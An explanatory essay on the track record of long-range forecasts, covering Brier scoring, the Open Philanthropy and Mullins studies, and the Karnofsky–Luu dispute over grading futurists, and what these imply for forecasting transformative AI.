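# What the record of long-range forecasts implies for forecasting transformative AI

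## The question and how forecasts are scored

A long-range forecast concerns something at least ten years ahead. Since the Second World War, planners, scientists and professional futurists have made many such forecasts about population, energy, war and new technology, and many of the target dates have passed. The accuracy of these forecasts has some practical bearing on the debate over artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect AI to change the world as deeply as the industrial revolution did, and to do so within a few years, while others expect this to take decades. Governments, companies and charities have to plan before they know who is right.

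A forecast about 2040 can't be scored until 2040, and waiting is not much of an option. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events are upon us, when only crude and hurried responses will remain. Experiments on forecasting face the same delay. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a large programme on AI risk, pointed out that the ideal study, which would test several methods on many long-range questions, would take ten years or more to produce results. So people turn to forecasts that others made long ago.

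In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, was guiding grants by a forecast that comes due in 2036. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), he put the chance of what he called transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He also mentioned that his organisation was trying to learn how past long-term predictions about technology had performed.

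### What the forecasts are about

Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed test with three conditions, any one of which is enough. The first is that AI systems can do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. The second is that AI systems can perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. The third is that AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition directly. He meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, because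 a system could transform the world through a few strengths and still be poor at everything else.

The threshold is still unclear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several definitions and finds it far from obvious what would count as a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy reported that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, and partly blamed common talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar. In his essay for Forethought, Ord sets the threshold at AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Two people can therefore name the same year but mean different events, and they may still disagree about whether it happened after the year has passed. Ord cites a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued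 that current systems count as AGI. He would set the threshold a bit higher, but he grants that the point is debatable.

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which some stated level of AI arrives. Half the probability falls before the median date, but most timelines also have a long tail of later dates, which the median does not show. Published medians run from the late 2020s to about 2050. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals across non-physical work, assuming it arrives before 2100. Some of the gap comes from the definitions,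 since replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming nearly everyone who does non-physical work.

### What the record could change

Old forecasts might bear on AI in more than one way, and it helps to keep the ways apart.

If people who confidently named dates in 1970 were mostly wrong, anyone equally confident about a date for AI today has reason to widen their range. This applies to "not before 2060" as much as to "by 2030".

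The question is which forecasting methods deserve weight. A forecaster can use intuition, average a survey of experts, or extrapolate a trend. These methods could have very different records, so one could have done rather well even if past forecasts were poor on average.

Forecasters estimate a new case from a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Choosing one for AI takes judgment about which past cases AI resembles. A good record of predicting the price of a manufactured part, for example, is little evidence of how well people can forecast AI unless AI progress behaves like that price. People can therefore agree on how accurate the old forecasts were and still disagree about whether they apply to AI.

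People disagree about what the record of long-range forecasts implies for transformative AI. Some think long-range forecasters have shown so little skill that nobody should be confident about when it will come or how dangerous it will be. Others put some trust in extrapolating measured trends, even over long horizons, because this seems to have worked better than intuition. Still others treat AI as an exception, since a technology that can take over the research that improves it might not follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

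Recent evidence partly supports each camp, though none of it covers ten years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts by AI researchers, company heads, superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and himself against 18 months of progress. Most had underestimated it. In early 2025 Todd was unsure whether the faster pace of improvement since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one held. That favours trend-followers, at least over 18 months and on the measures he used. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that those measures overstate what the systems can do. He cites data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where the systems manage much shorter tasks than the extrapolated trends imply.

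The case for AI as an exception has also gained support. Using estimates from the evaluation organisation METR, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their own model, and even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. METR's figures are loose, but if the estimate is right, AI is contributing to its own development sooner than expected. It would also mean that the people who had modelled this feedback most carefully got its timing wrong, as the humble camp would predict.

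### From hit rates to Brier scores

The simplest way to grade a set of predictions is the hit rate, the share that a judge marks correct. It works on forecasts that give no probabilities, but it does not account for how sure the forecaster was, so it scores a 55% forecast of rain the same as a 99% forecast.

The usual remedy is the Brier score. For one yes-or-no event it is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and lower is better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, work through the case of a 90% forecast:

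- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.
- Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

A forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts. Someone who says 90% gets a very small penalty when right, but a single miss adds as much penalty as 81 hits.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by "hedging" or by playing the system. His version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at exactly double the modern figure. The property he was after survives in both. Take a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is *p* but announces *f*. The score to expect is

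*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

and the last term vanishes only when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21. Rounding up to certainty, to sound decisive, raises that to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 80% likely come true. Resolution is skill at giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone can be strong in either skill and completely lack the other.

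Suppose that in 1990 three forecasters, Ames, Boyd and Cole, each assign probabilities to the same ten statements about the world in 2010. Five turn out true. Someone who later finds the list without the probabilities can report only the same 50% hit rate for all three.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 90% to all ten | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |
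| Boyd | 50% to all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cole | 80% to five (four came true), 20% to five (one came true) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Ames was badly overconfident. Boyd was perfectly calibrated but could not tell the true statements from the false ones. Cole was calibrated and could mostly tell them apart.

The columns fit together through a formula that Tetlock and colleagues also use:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

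To calculate the calibration error, we group the forecasts by stated probability, square the gap between that probability and the share of events in the group that happened, and average over all forecasts. For Ames that is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. Resolution is the average, again over all forecasts, of the squared gap between each group's share and the share for the whole list. The events in Cole's two groups happened 80% and 20% of the time, against 50% overall, so Cole's resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. It equals *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the share of all the events that happened, and is 0.25 here.

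### Difficulty and baselines

A bare hit rate leaves out how hard the questions were, as well as how confident the forecaster was. Suppose Ames names one answer to each of ten new questions and gets five right. If every question had two equally likely answers, guessing would have got about five right too. If every question had ten equally likely answers, guessing would have got about one, so five is impressive. If every question asked whether some quantity that had risen for forty years would be higher in 2010, the rule "it keeps rising" might have got all ten right, and Ames would have done worse than that simple rule.

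A baseline is a simple forecasting method that a forecaster has to beat to show skill. For old forecasts, Open Philanthropy suggests either simply extending the earlier trend, where data exist, or using a poll of broadly educated people taken when the forecasts were made. Tetlock and colleagues use "nothing changes", which gives every possible change a probability of zero, and the base rate, which gives each event a probability equal to how often events of that kind occurred.

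The choice of baseline matters because some baselines depend on information that was not available when the forecasts were made. In Brier's own example, a forecaster made ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored just under 0.10 on the modern scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, but only someone who already knew the outcomes could have picked 30%. A forecaster with no skill beyond the climate records might have said 20% every time and scored 0.22. The difference between the two baselines is trivial for rain, but it can be large for a technology that has no history when the forecast is made. A forecaster who scores slightly worse than a baseline built in hindsight may still have known something useful.

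Brier scores can also mislead when events are rare. If five countries out of a hundred will change their borders in some period, a forecaster who gives every country a zero chance of change earns a Brier score of 0.05, which is much better than Cole's 0.16 but reflects no insight. So raw scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. The Brier score is also a poor guide to forecasts of catastrophe, because it hardly separates small probabilities from tiny ones. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and someone who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 0.998. The logarithmic score, which Tetlock and colleagues report alongside Brier's, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Those two people would score about 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who had called the disaster impossible would get an infinitely bad score.

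These measures are of little use for a single forecast about AI, because calibration and resolution are properties of many forecasts and the arrival of transformative AI is a single event. A timeline can be split into separate claims, such as a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, but one date settles them all, so they are far from independent tests. Much of the appeal of old forecasts is that they offer hundreds of separate outcomes. But Open Philanthropy found that the people who made them seldom wrote down a probability, so most of these forecasts can be scored only by hit rate.

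## The 2019 search for a usable record of long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead have been. He worked for Open Philanthropy, whose staff forecast the results of grants when deciding whether to make them. Most of the arguments he had come across for or against long-range forecasting were anecdotal, citing a few old predictions that looked prescient or had failed badly.

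He looked instead for studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts, and found only a few. He also gathered some old forecasts to grade himself, but soon decided the results wouldn't be worth the effort. Eventually he commissioned a new study from a team that had done this sort of work before. He concluded that it is "difficult to learn much of value" from the record, and gave seven reasons.

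### Seven obstacles

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and it was a bit high, since the real figure was about 370. It is harder to grade a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess counts, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it failed on most other readings. Another 1964 forecast was for "wide access" to a central store of data between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the date when this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions.

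A forecaster can make a vague claim possible to score by naming a judge and forecasting the judge's verdict. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a question about whether a disputed kind of nuclear reaction would be shown to work before 2019. Two named people were to decide, with three physicists to settle any disagreement. The forecast is then partly about how the judges will decide. Few old forecasts included such an arrangement, and most AI timelines don't either, though "transformative AI" leaves about as much to judgment as "high-IQ machines" did.

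Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The graders found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Carie Mullins, 2018), the study that Muehlhauser commissioned, describes forecasts about gross national product, a measure that fell out of use, and about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist.

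Two further obstacles are missing probabilities and missing baselines. When past forecasters mentioned confidence at all, they usually wrote "possibly" or "likely", which readers interpret in very different ways. Muehlhauser repeats a story that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy may well have taken them as encouragement.

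It is also unclear how hard the forecasters were trying to be right. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent long-range studies, or their funders, ever went back to check the forecasts. Forecasters who expect no check may put being interesting ahead of being right, so the old record may understate how well people can forecast when they know that someone will score them.

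The sixth obstacle is that, without a randomised experiment, it is hard to tell whether one forecasting method scored better than another because it was a better method. The forecasters who used it may also have had easier questions or more time.

The last problem is relevance. Muehlhauser compared his colleagues with the experts in Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting, which avoid most of the other problems but had produced few results for forecasts of ten years or more. The colleagues had some advantages, such as training in calibration and knowledge of Tetlock's findings. But they wrote their forecasts quickly and often vaguely, and some concerned events that, like transformative AI, had never happened before.

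### The studies that already existed

Muehlhauser lists four studies and thinks all of them have many of these problems. They include Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) and Kott and Perconti (2018), which assesses forecasts of military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. Albright (2002) graded technology forecasts from a 1967 book and judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, but fewer than about 50% in every other field.

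The fourth had an especially transparent method, so Muehlhauser turned to its team for more. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen.

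The work began as a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team verified 310 forecasts in the first round and drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents in a 2012 extension. The team considered 2,092 of them clear enough to assess but could verify only 1,055. In that larger set, six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a random guess.

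So about half of the assessable forecasts dropped out before anyone scored them. Those that remained are probably skewed towards things that somebody kept measuring, which may also be easier to extrapolate. The finding that shorter forecasts do better than longer ones is plausible, but it doesn't measure how good a twenty-year forecast is.

### The commissioned study

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether those findings held for long-range forecasts on other subjects. Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents dating from 1964 to 2000, favouring serious work for demanding readers. They included the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The team published its plan in advance. Mullins took 769 forecasts from 16 of the documents, found 761 assessable and verified 435. About 41% of those needed at least moderate interpretation, and only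 22% needed none.

A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Mullins then dropped twelve failures with extremely large timing errors and compared the methods.

| Method | Successes | Hit rate | Documents | Average timing error, where the event happened |
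|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 78 | 49% | 3 | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 36 | 42% | 1 | 7.3 years |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% | 5 | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 128 | 31% | 4 | 6.7 years |
| Asking experts | 10 of 58 | 17% | 1 | 10.1 years |

The gap between quantitative trends and expert opinion is large, and it would matter for AI, where people rely on both. But the gap is much weaker evidence because the forecasts come from so few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, the same one that forecast high-IQ machines, and all the qualitative trend forecasts come from one NASA report. The table is therefore largely a comparison of a handful of reports about different subjects.

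Accuracy also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Among those that used quantitative trends, NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 forecasts right and a United Nations report on agriculture got 2 of 10. The graders needed moderate interpretation for 79% of the NASA forecasts, so they may have been generous. They may instead have been too harsh on RAND. One of its forecasts said the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942, so the graders suspected that they were misreading it.

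The 2012 extension also found that quantitative trend analysis had the highest success rate, and because it covered 300 documents, one odd report could not have produced that result. But the same team did both studies with much the same rules. Together, the studies still give some reason to lean towards trend extrapolation over unaided opinion, though they don't show that it works for a technology as unusual as AI.

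Mullins reports that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but this covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. If someone predicted a technology for 1990 and it still doesn't exist, the forecast was far too early, yet its error is missing from the average. This limits how reassuring the finding is about AI timelines, because long-range forecasts overall could still be strongly biased towards optimism.

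### Forecasts read as dates

Open Philanthropy found a deeper problem with the study. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first occur around a certain year. This works for a forecast such as "the first crewed landing on Mars will come in 2030", but many of the old forecasts had a different form.

In 1975, a forecaster described the antennas that deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. The graders found that the stations already had them in 1972, so they marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. But the forecaster had not said when the stations would first have them.

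Forecasts of quantities have a similar problem. In 1978, someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%. Most people would call that a near miss, but the forecast counted as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed an error of only about three and a half years for a twelve-year forecast.

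The same reading can also make a forecaster look more accurate than they were. One forecast was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and another was that the world's population would be below seven billion that year. Neither describes an event that could come early or late, but many forecasts of this kind received a timing error of zero, as though the forecaster had predicted the year exactly. These scoring mistakes help some forecasters and hurt others, so nobody can correct the overall hit rate by simply raising or lowering it.

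Forecasts about the arrival of transformative AI are claims about when something will first happen. The useful comparison would be only with old forecasts of the same kind, and someone might be able to pick these out using the study's published spreadsheets. Open Philanthropy suggested that others could re-score the data by other methods, but advised against drawing major conclusions from the existing analysis.

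### The comparison with guessing

Mullins concluded that all seven methods in the study predict better than an uninformed guess. (The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.) Muehlhauser writes that he isn't convinced by the study's null model, the random guesser with which it compares the forecasts, or by the one in Fye and colleagues' paper.

One fault is in the statistical test. Mullins estimated that a guesser would succeed 21% of the time, then tested whether each method did significantly worse. None did, and Mullins concluded that they all did better. But expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time. With only 58 forecasts, the shortfall could easily be luck, so the proper conclusion is that the experts were indistinguishable from guessing. The other four methods in the table had success rates well above the guesser's, if one accepts the 21% estimate.

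Mullins's calculation of a guesser's odds is hard to accept. The odds are one in three for a political question with three fixed answers, such as whether a country's borders will expand, shrink or stay the same. An open-ended forecast about the year 2000 has no list of answers, so Mullins had to invent one. The calculation assumes that the event falls within a 59-year span, with every year equally likely. That span is the longest forecast in the trimmed sample, 36 years, plus the largest remaining timing error, 23 years, so the guesser's odds depend on errors that nobody could have known in advance. The calculation also assumes that every event eventually happens, and it averages over forecasts of 1 to 36 years although the sample has none shorter than ten.

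This affects estimates of how fast accuracy declines. Mullins found almost no decline: 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, and 37% of those over twenty years. But the margin for error grows with the length of the forecast, from a six-year window for a ten-year forecast to an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year one. If the event could fall anywhere in 59 years, a guess would land in the first window about 10% of the time and the second about 31%. By that comparison, the ten-year forecasts were far better than chance and the longest ones only slightly better. The comparison has all the faults just described, so it isn't good evidence that skill declines with forecast length, but it does show that Mullins's nearly constant success rate is poor evidence that skill lasts.

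### What a weak record supports

Muehlhauser's result gives little reason for humility about AI, because the poor state of the record is very little evidence of how good the forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s were. Whether they were highly skilled or hopeless, their reports would still be full of vague wording, without probabilities, and nobody would have checked them.

These studies don't establish that long-range forecasts nearly always fail or that they have proved reliable, so the track record is not a good reason either to dismiss AI timelines or to trust them. A sceptic might answer that forecasters should have to demonstrate skill before anyone acts on their predictions. That is a reasonable rule for a cautious planner, but it is a choice about the burden of proof, and it also applies to confident forecasts of a late date.

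Another reply is that Muehlhauser's question was too broad. The Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody can predict how a coin tossed then will land. Any overall score for long-range forecasting therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The commissioned study has a milder version of this problem, because its 35% would rise if it included more NASA forecasts and fall if it included more from RAND.

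This seems right, and it favours a narrower search. It would be enough to sort questions into types, such as the growth of a measured quantity or the date of a first invention, and score each type separately, without estimating the average predictability of every possible statement. An AI timeline usually combines several of these types. A forecaster may have good grounds for predicting how much computing power companies will use in 2035 but very poor grounds for predicting how the resulting systems will affect the economy.

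### Studies since 2019

Muehlhauser asked readers to tell him of any study that graded a large and reasonably varied set of long-range forecasts without these limitations. No later study clearly qualifies, though some avoid several of them.

Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used long runs of annual data from different countries to test statistical models that forecast up to 50 years ahead. They gave each model only the data up to some past year and compared its forecast with what followed. The models produced ranges that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. For growth in income per person, inflation and growth in labour productivity, the ranges from several models contained the outcome close to 68% of the time in the median country. This is encouraging for long-range calibration, but Muehlhauser had deliberately excluded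 studies confined to a few economic indicators. Some of the methods also date from 2016, so forecasters in 1970 could not have used them.

Open Philanthropy has also checked its own forecasts. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that longer time horizons did not hurt accuracy. The predictions were about grants, such as whether a grantee would reach a milestone within a year, and those made after Muehlhauser's post were less than three years old when Prieto's report came out.

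The closest match is the later work by Tetlock and colleagues, which scores explicit probability forecasts over periods of up to 25 years and compares them with baselines. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy added a note to Muehlhauser's post pointing readers to it. That study avoids most of the problems of wording and scoring, but its questions concern slow changes in world politics, so its relevance to a new technology is open to dispute.

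## Karnofsky and Luu: two verdicts on the futurists' record

In 2022, Karnofsky and Luu drew opposite lessons for AI from the accuracy of old predictions about technology. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common reaction, which he credits to the economist Tyler Cowen, was to ask how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, without picking those who are famous for getting big things right. The earlier search had not settled this, so Karnofsky tried something simpler and commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions by three science-fiction writers. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he wrote that he thought they had done all right.

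Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored predictions by professional futurists and found that very few had come true. He argued that Karnofsky's forecasts about AI had much the same faults as theirs.

### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted people who had made reasonably thoughtful predictions about things a bit like advances in AI, but who weren't famous for being right. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He counted only the predictions in their nonfiction.

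In about eight weeks, the Arb team gathered 475 files covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction and pulled out every prediction they could find. With the help of contractors, they marked each one right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses) and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. Most of the predictions had no date, so the team generally assumed the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then kept the 458 predictions with a time span of at least 30 years.

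| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate, ambiguous left out | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky admits that no clear benchmark separates a good hit rate from a bad one, so he read the predictions and judged them by how hard they seemed. Asimov impressed him. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He was wrong, though, to expect ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke seemed solid but less impressive, since many of his hits amounted to saying that progress would not be very exciting. Heinlein looked bad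 because he predicted a lot of outlandish space travel, and some of his hits were predictions such as that there would be no time travel.

Karnofsky calls the three "mediocre" overall, which he distinguishes from hopeless. Leech (2022) similarly concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report* that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

The comparison depends heavily on the difficulty ratings. Without the difficult predictions, the three writers score almost the same, at 42% for Asimov, 45% for Clarke and 42% for Heinlein. Heinlein's poor showing therefore comes from 17 difficult predictions, and the praise for Asimov depends on the graders having judged difficulty well. They were guessing, decades later, how far each prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. The top rating was labelled "prescient, no trend to go off", and it is easier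 to call a prediction prescient when you know it came true. This bias might explain why Clarke did better on difficult predictions than on the rest. It can't have been overwhelming, though, or Heinlein's 16 difficult misses would have been rated less difficult.

The graders also changed some difficulty ratings. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth and do business from Tahiti as easily as from London. The graders first counted this as difficult but later lowered its rating to a 3. Karnofsky disagrees with the lower rating and thinks the prediction is more impressive than any of the Clarke predictions that kept a 4.

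### Luu's futurists

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Several had made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to grade. Of the three who had made enough gradable predictions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 8 of 79 (10%). Kaku's figure covers only part of one book, because Luu stopped partway through.

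These hit rates are far below those of the science-fiction writers, even though most of the predictions looked only about 5 to 25 years ahead. Luu blames a habit of applying one or two big ideas to every subject without understanding the subject. Kurzweil, for example, had a theory that progress accelerates in every field, and he rounded the data up to fit it. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, the real increase at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

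For contrast, Luu looked at people with deep knowledge of their field. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his 2004 predictions about computing. He also admired the 1990s memos in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives described how the internet would develop in much more detail than any futurist did.

It is plausible that expertise helps, but Luu's examples are weak evidence for it. Luu says he picked the successful forecasters from memory, so he already knew they had done well. Most of Yegge's predictions were for the next five to ten years, and the Microsoft memos gave no dates to check. Luu also mentions a later Microsoft chief executive, Steve Ballmer, who had equally good information and said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share. None of this shows whether experts can make good forecasts twenty or thirty years ahead.

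### The same predictions under different rules

Luu also reviewed some of Arb's grades and often disagreed with Arb about whether a sentence was a prediction at all. In 1983 Asimov wrote that the consequences of waste and pollution would become more apparent and unbearable with time, and that he hoped technology would be helping to reverse the damage by 2019. Arb marked this unambiguously right. Luu wouldn't score it, because Asimov only expected an existing trend to grow somewhat. Arb also gave full marks to a passage suggesting that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the fullest. Luu would exclude that too, since nothing could have proved it wrong.

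Luu is right about these. They are easy to get right, and a forecaster can make as many of them as they like. The World Economic Forum's *In 1983, Isaac Asimov predicted the world of 2019* (2019) similarly calls some of the successful forecasts about computers in Asimov's article "a bit broad and obvious", including the forecast that computerization would continue.

But Luu's rules can also exclude useful information. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009. Luu grants that this was technically true but doesn't count it, because he considers raw operations per second a silly way to measure a computer. Someone who forecasts AI from the price of computing power would surely want it included, since few, if any, of Kurzweil's other predictions are closer to the quantity they rely on.

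Kurzweil also expected massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms to be in wide use by 2019. Luu marks this wrong, pointing to the word "and". That is fair if the prediction is read literally, because genetic algorithms never became nearly as widely used as neural nets. But modern AI is built on neural nets, so the prediction would have helped a reader in 1999 who wanted to know where AI was heading.

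Strict grading isn't always consistent either. Luu gives opposite grades to two of Dixon's predictions that were both too cautious. In 1998 Dixon wrote that thousands of amateurs would broadcast over the internet from their bedrooms to audiences of a few dozen or a few hundred. Luu marks him wrong for drastically underestimating how many people would do it. Dixon also wrote that digital cameras would rival film by 2020. They rivaled film much sooner, but Luu marks him right because the statement is true as written.

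### How much of the gap is grading

The hit rates differ partly because Karnofsky left ambiguous predictions and near misses out of his percentages, while Luu thinks near misses should count as misses. Counting both groups as wrong lowers the three writers' combined hit rate from 44% to 37%. This is harsher than Luu's own rule, which would exclude truly ambiguous predictions, and he agrees that the writers still did much better than his futurists. He thinks a stricter reading would also turn many of Arb's hits into misses, but he did not regrade the whole set.

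Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom both sides discuss, and his score can vary widely with the grading rules. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, organised volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, first those about 2009 and later those about 2019. Karnofsky used their results. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had founded an organisation with Kurzweil, claimed a much higher score for him.

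| Who graded Kurzweil | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diamandis | Correct, or "essentially correct" | 86% |
| Volunteers, predictions for 2009 | True or weakly true | about half |
| Volunteers, predictions for 2019 | True or weakly true | about a quarter |
| Luu | True as written | 7% |

The sets of predictions overlap but aren't the same, so the grading rules don't account for all of the difference in scores. Still, Diamandis was citing the same Wikipedia list that Luu graded. The range of scores for this one man is wider than the gap between Asimov's score and Dixon's.

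Luu also objects to the volunteers' figures for 2019. The volunteers scored each prediction from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and 12% of all their votes were "true". But they skipped predictions as they pleased, so a share of the votes is not a share of the predictions. When Luu averaged the scores for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 (3%) rounded to "true". He is right that the pooled votes are hard to interpret, but averaging pulls scores towards the middle, so a prediction rounds to "true" only if nearly everyone agrees. Similarly, 52% of the votes were "false", but only 32 predictions (30%) had averages that rounded to "false". The 3% figure is therefore partly a result of averaging.

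The choice of forecasters also affects the verdict. Karnofsky tried hard to avoid picking winners, but one commenter on his post doubted that he had fully succeeded, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may be less likely to end up among the Big Three. Another pointed out that Asimov wrote a huge amount of popular science and was well known as a futurologist, so he was not a random clever person making guesses. Luu's futurists may have had the opposite bias, since people who write books about the future for a living gain from making large and frequent claims.

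Nobody has graded both groups under both sets of rules, so we can't say exactly how much each factor contributes. Blaming everything on leniency would go too far, since Luu himself puts the writers ahead.

### Corrections and machine graders

Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they could show to be wrong, and changed some figures as a result. In 1949, for instance, Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net and a "multiple electronic brain" would control all aircraft. Arb's published data counted this as correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. A commenter said Heinlein plainly meant a central computer flying the planes. The person who collected the data agreed and changed the grade to ambiguous, but the commenter still considered the prediction a complete miss.

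The same commenter wanted another of Heinlein's grades raised. Heinlein had written that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. Arb took this as a failed prediction of cheap commercial trips to other planets. The commenter took it to mean the technology would be available to anyone willing to pay the enormous cost. They argued over what "cash on delivery" implied in 1950 and didn't settle it.

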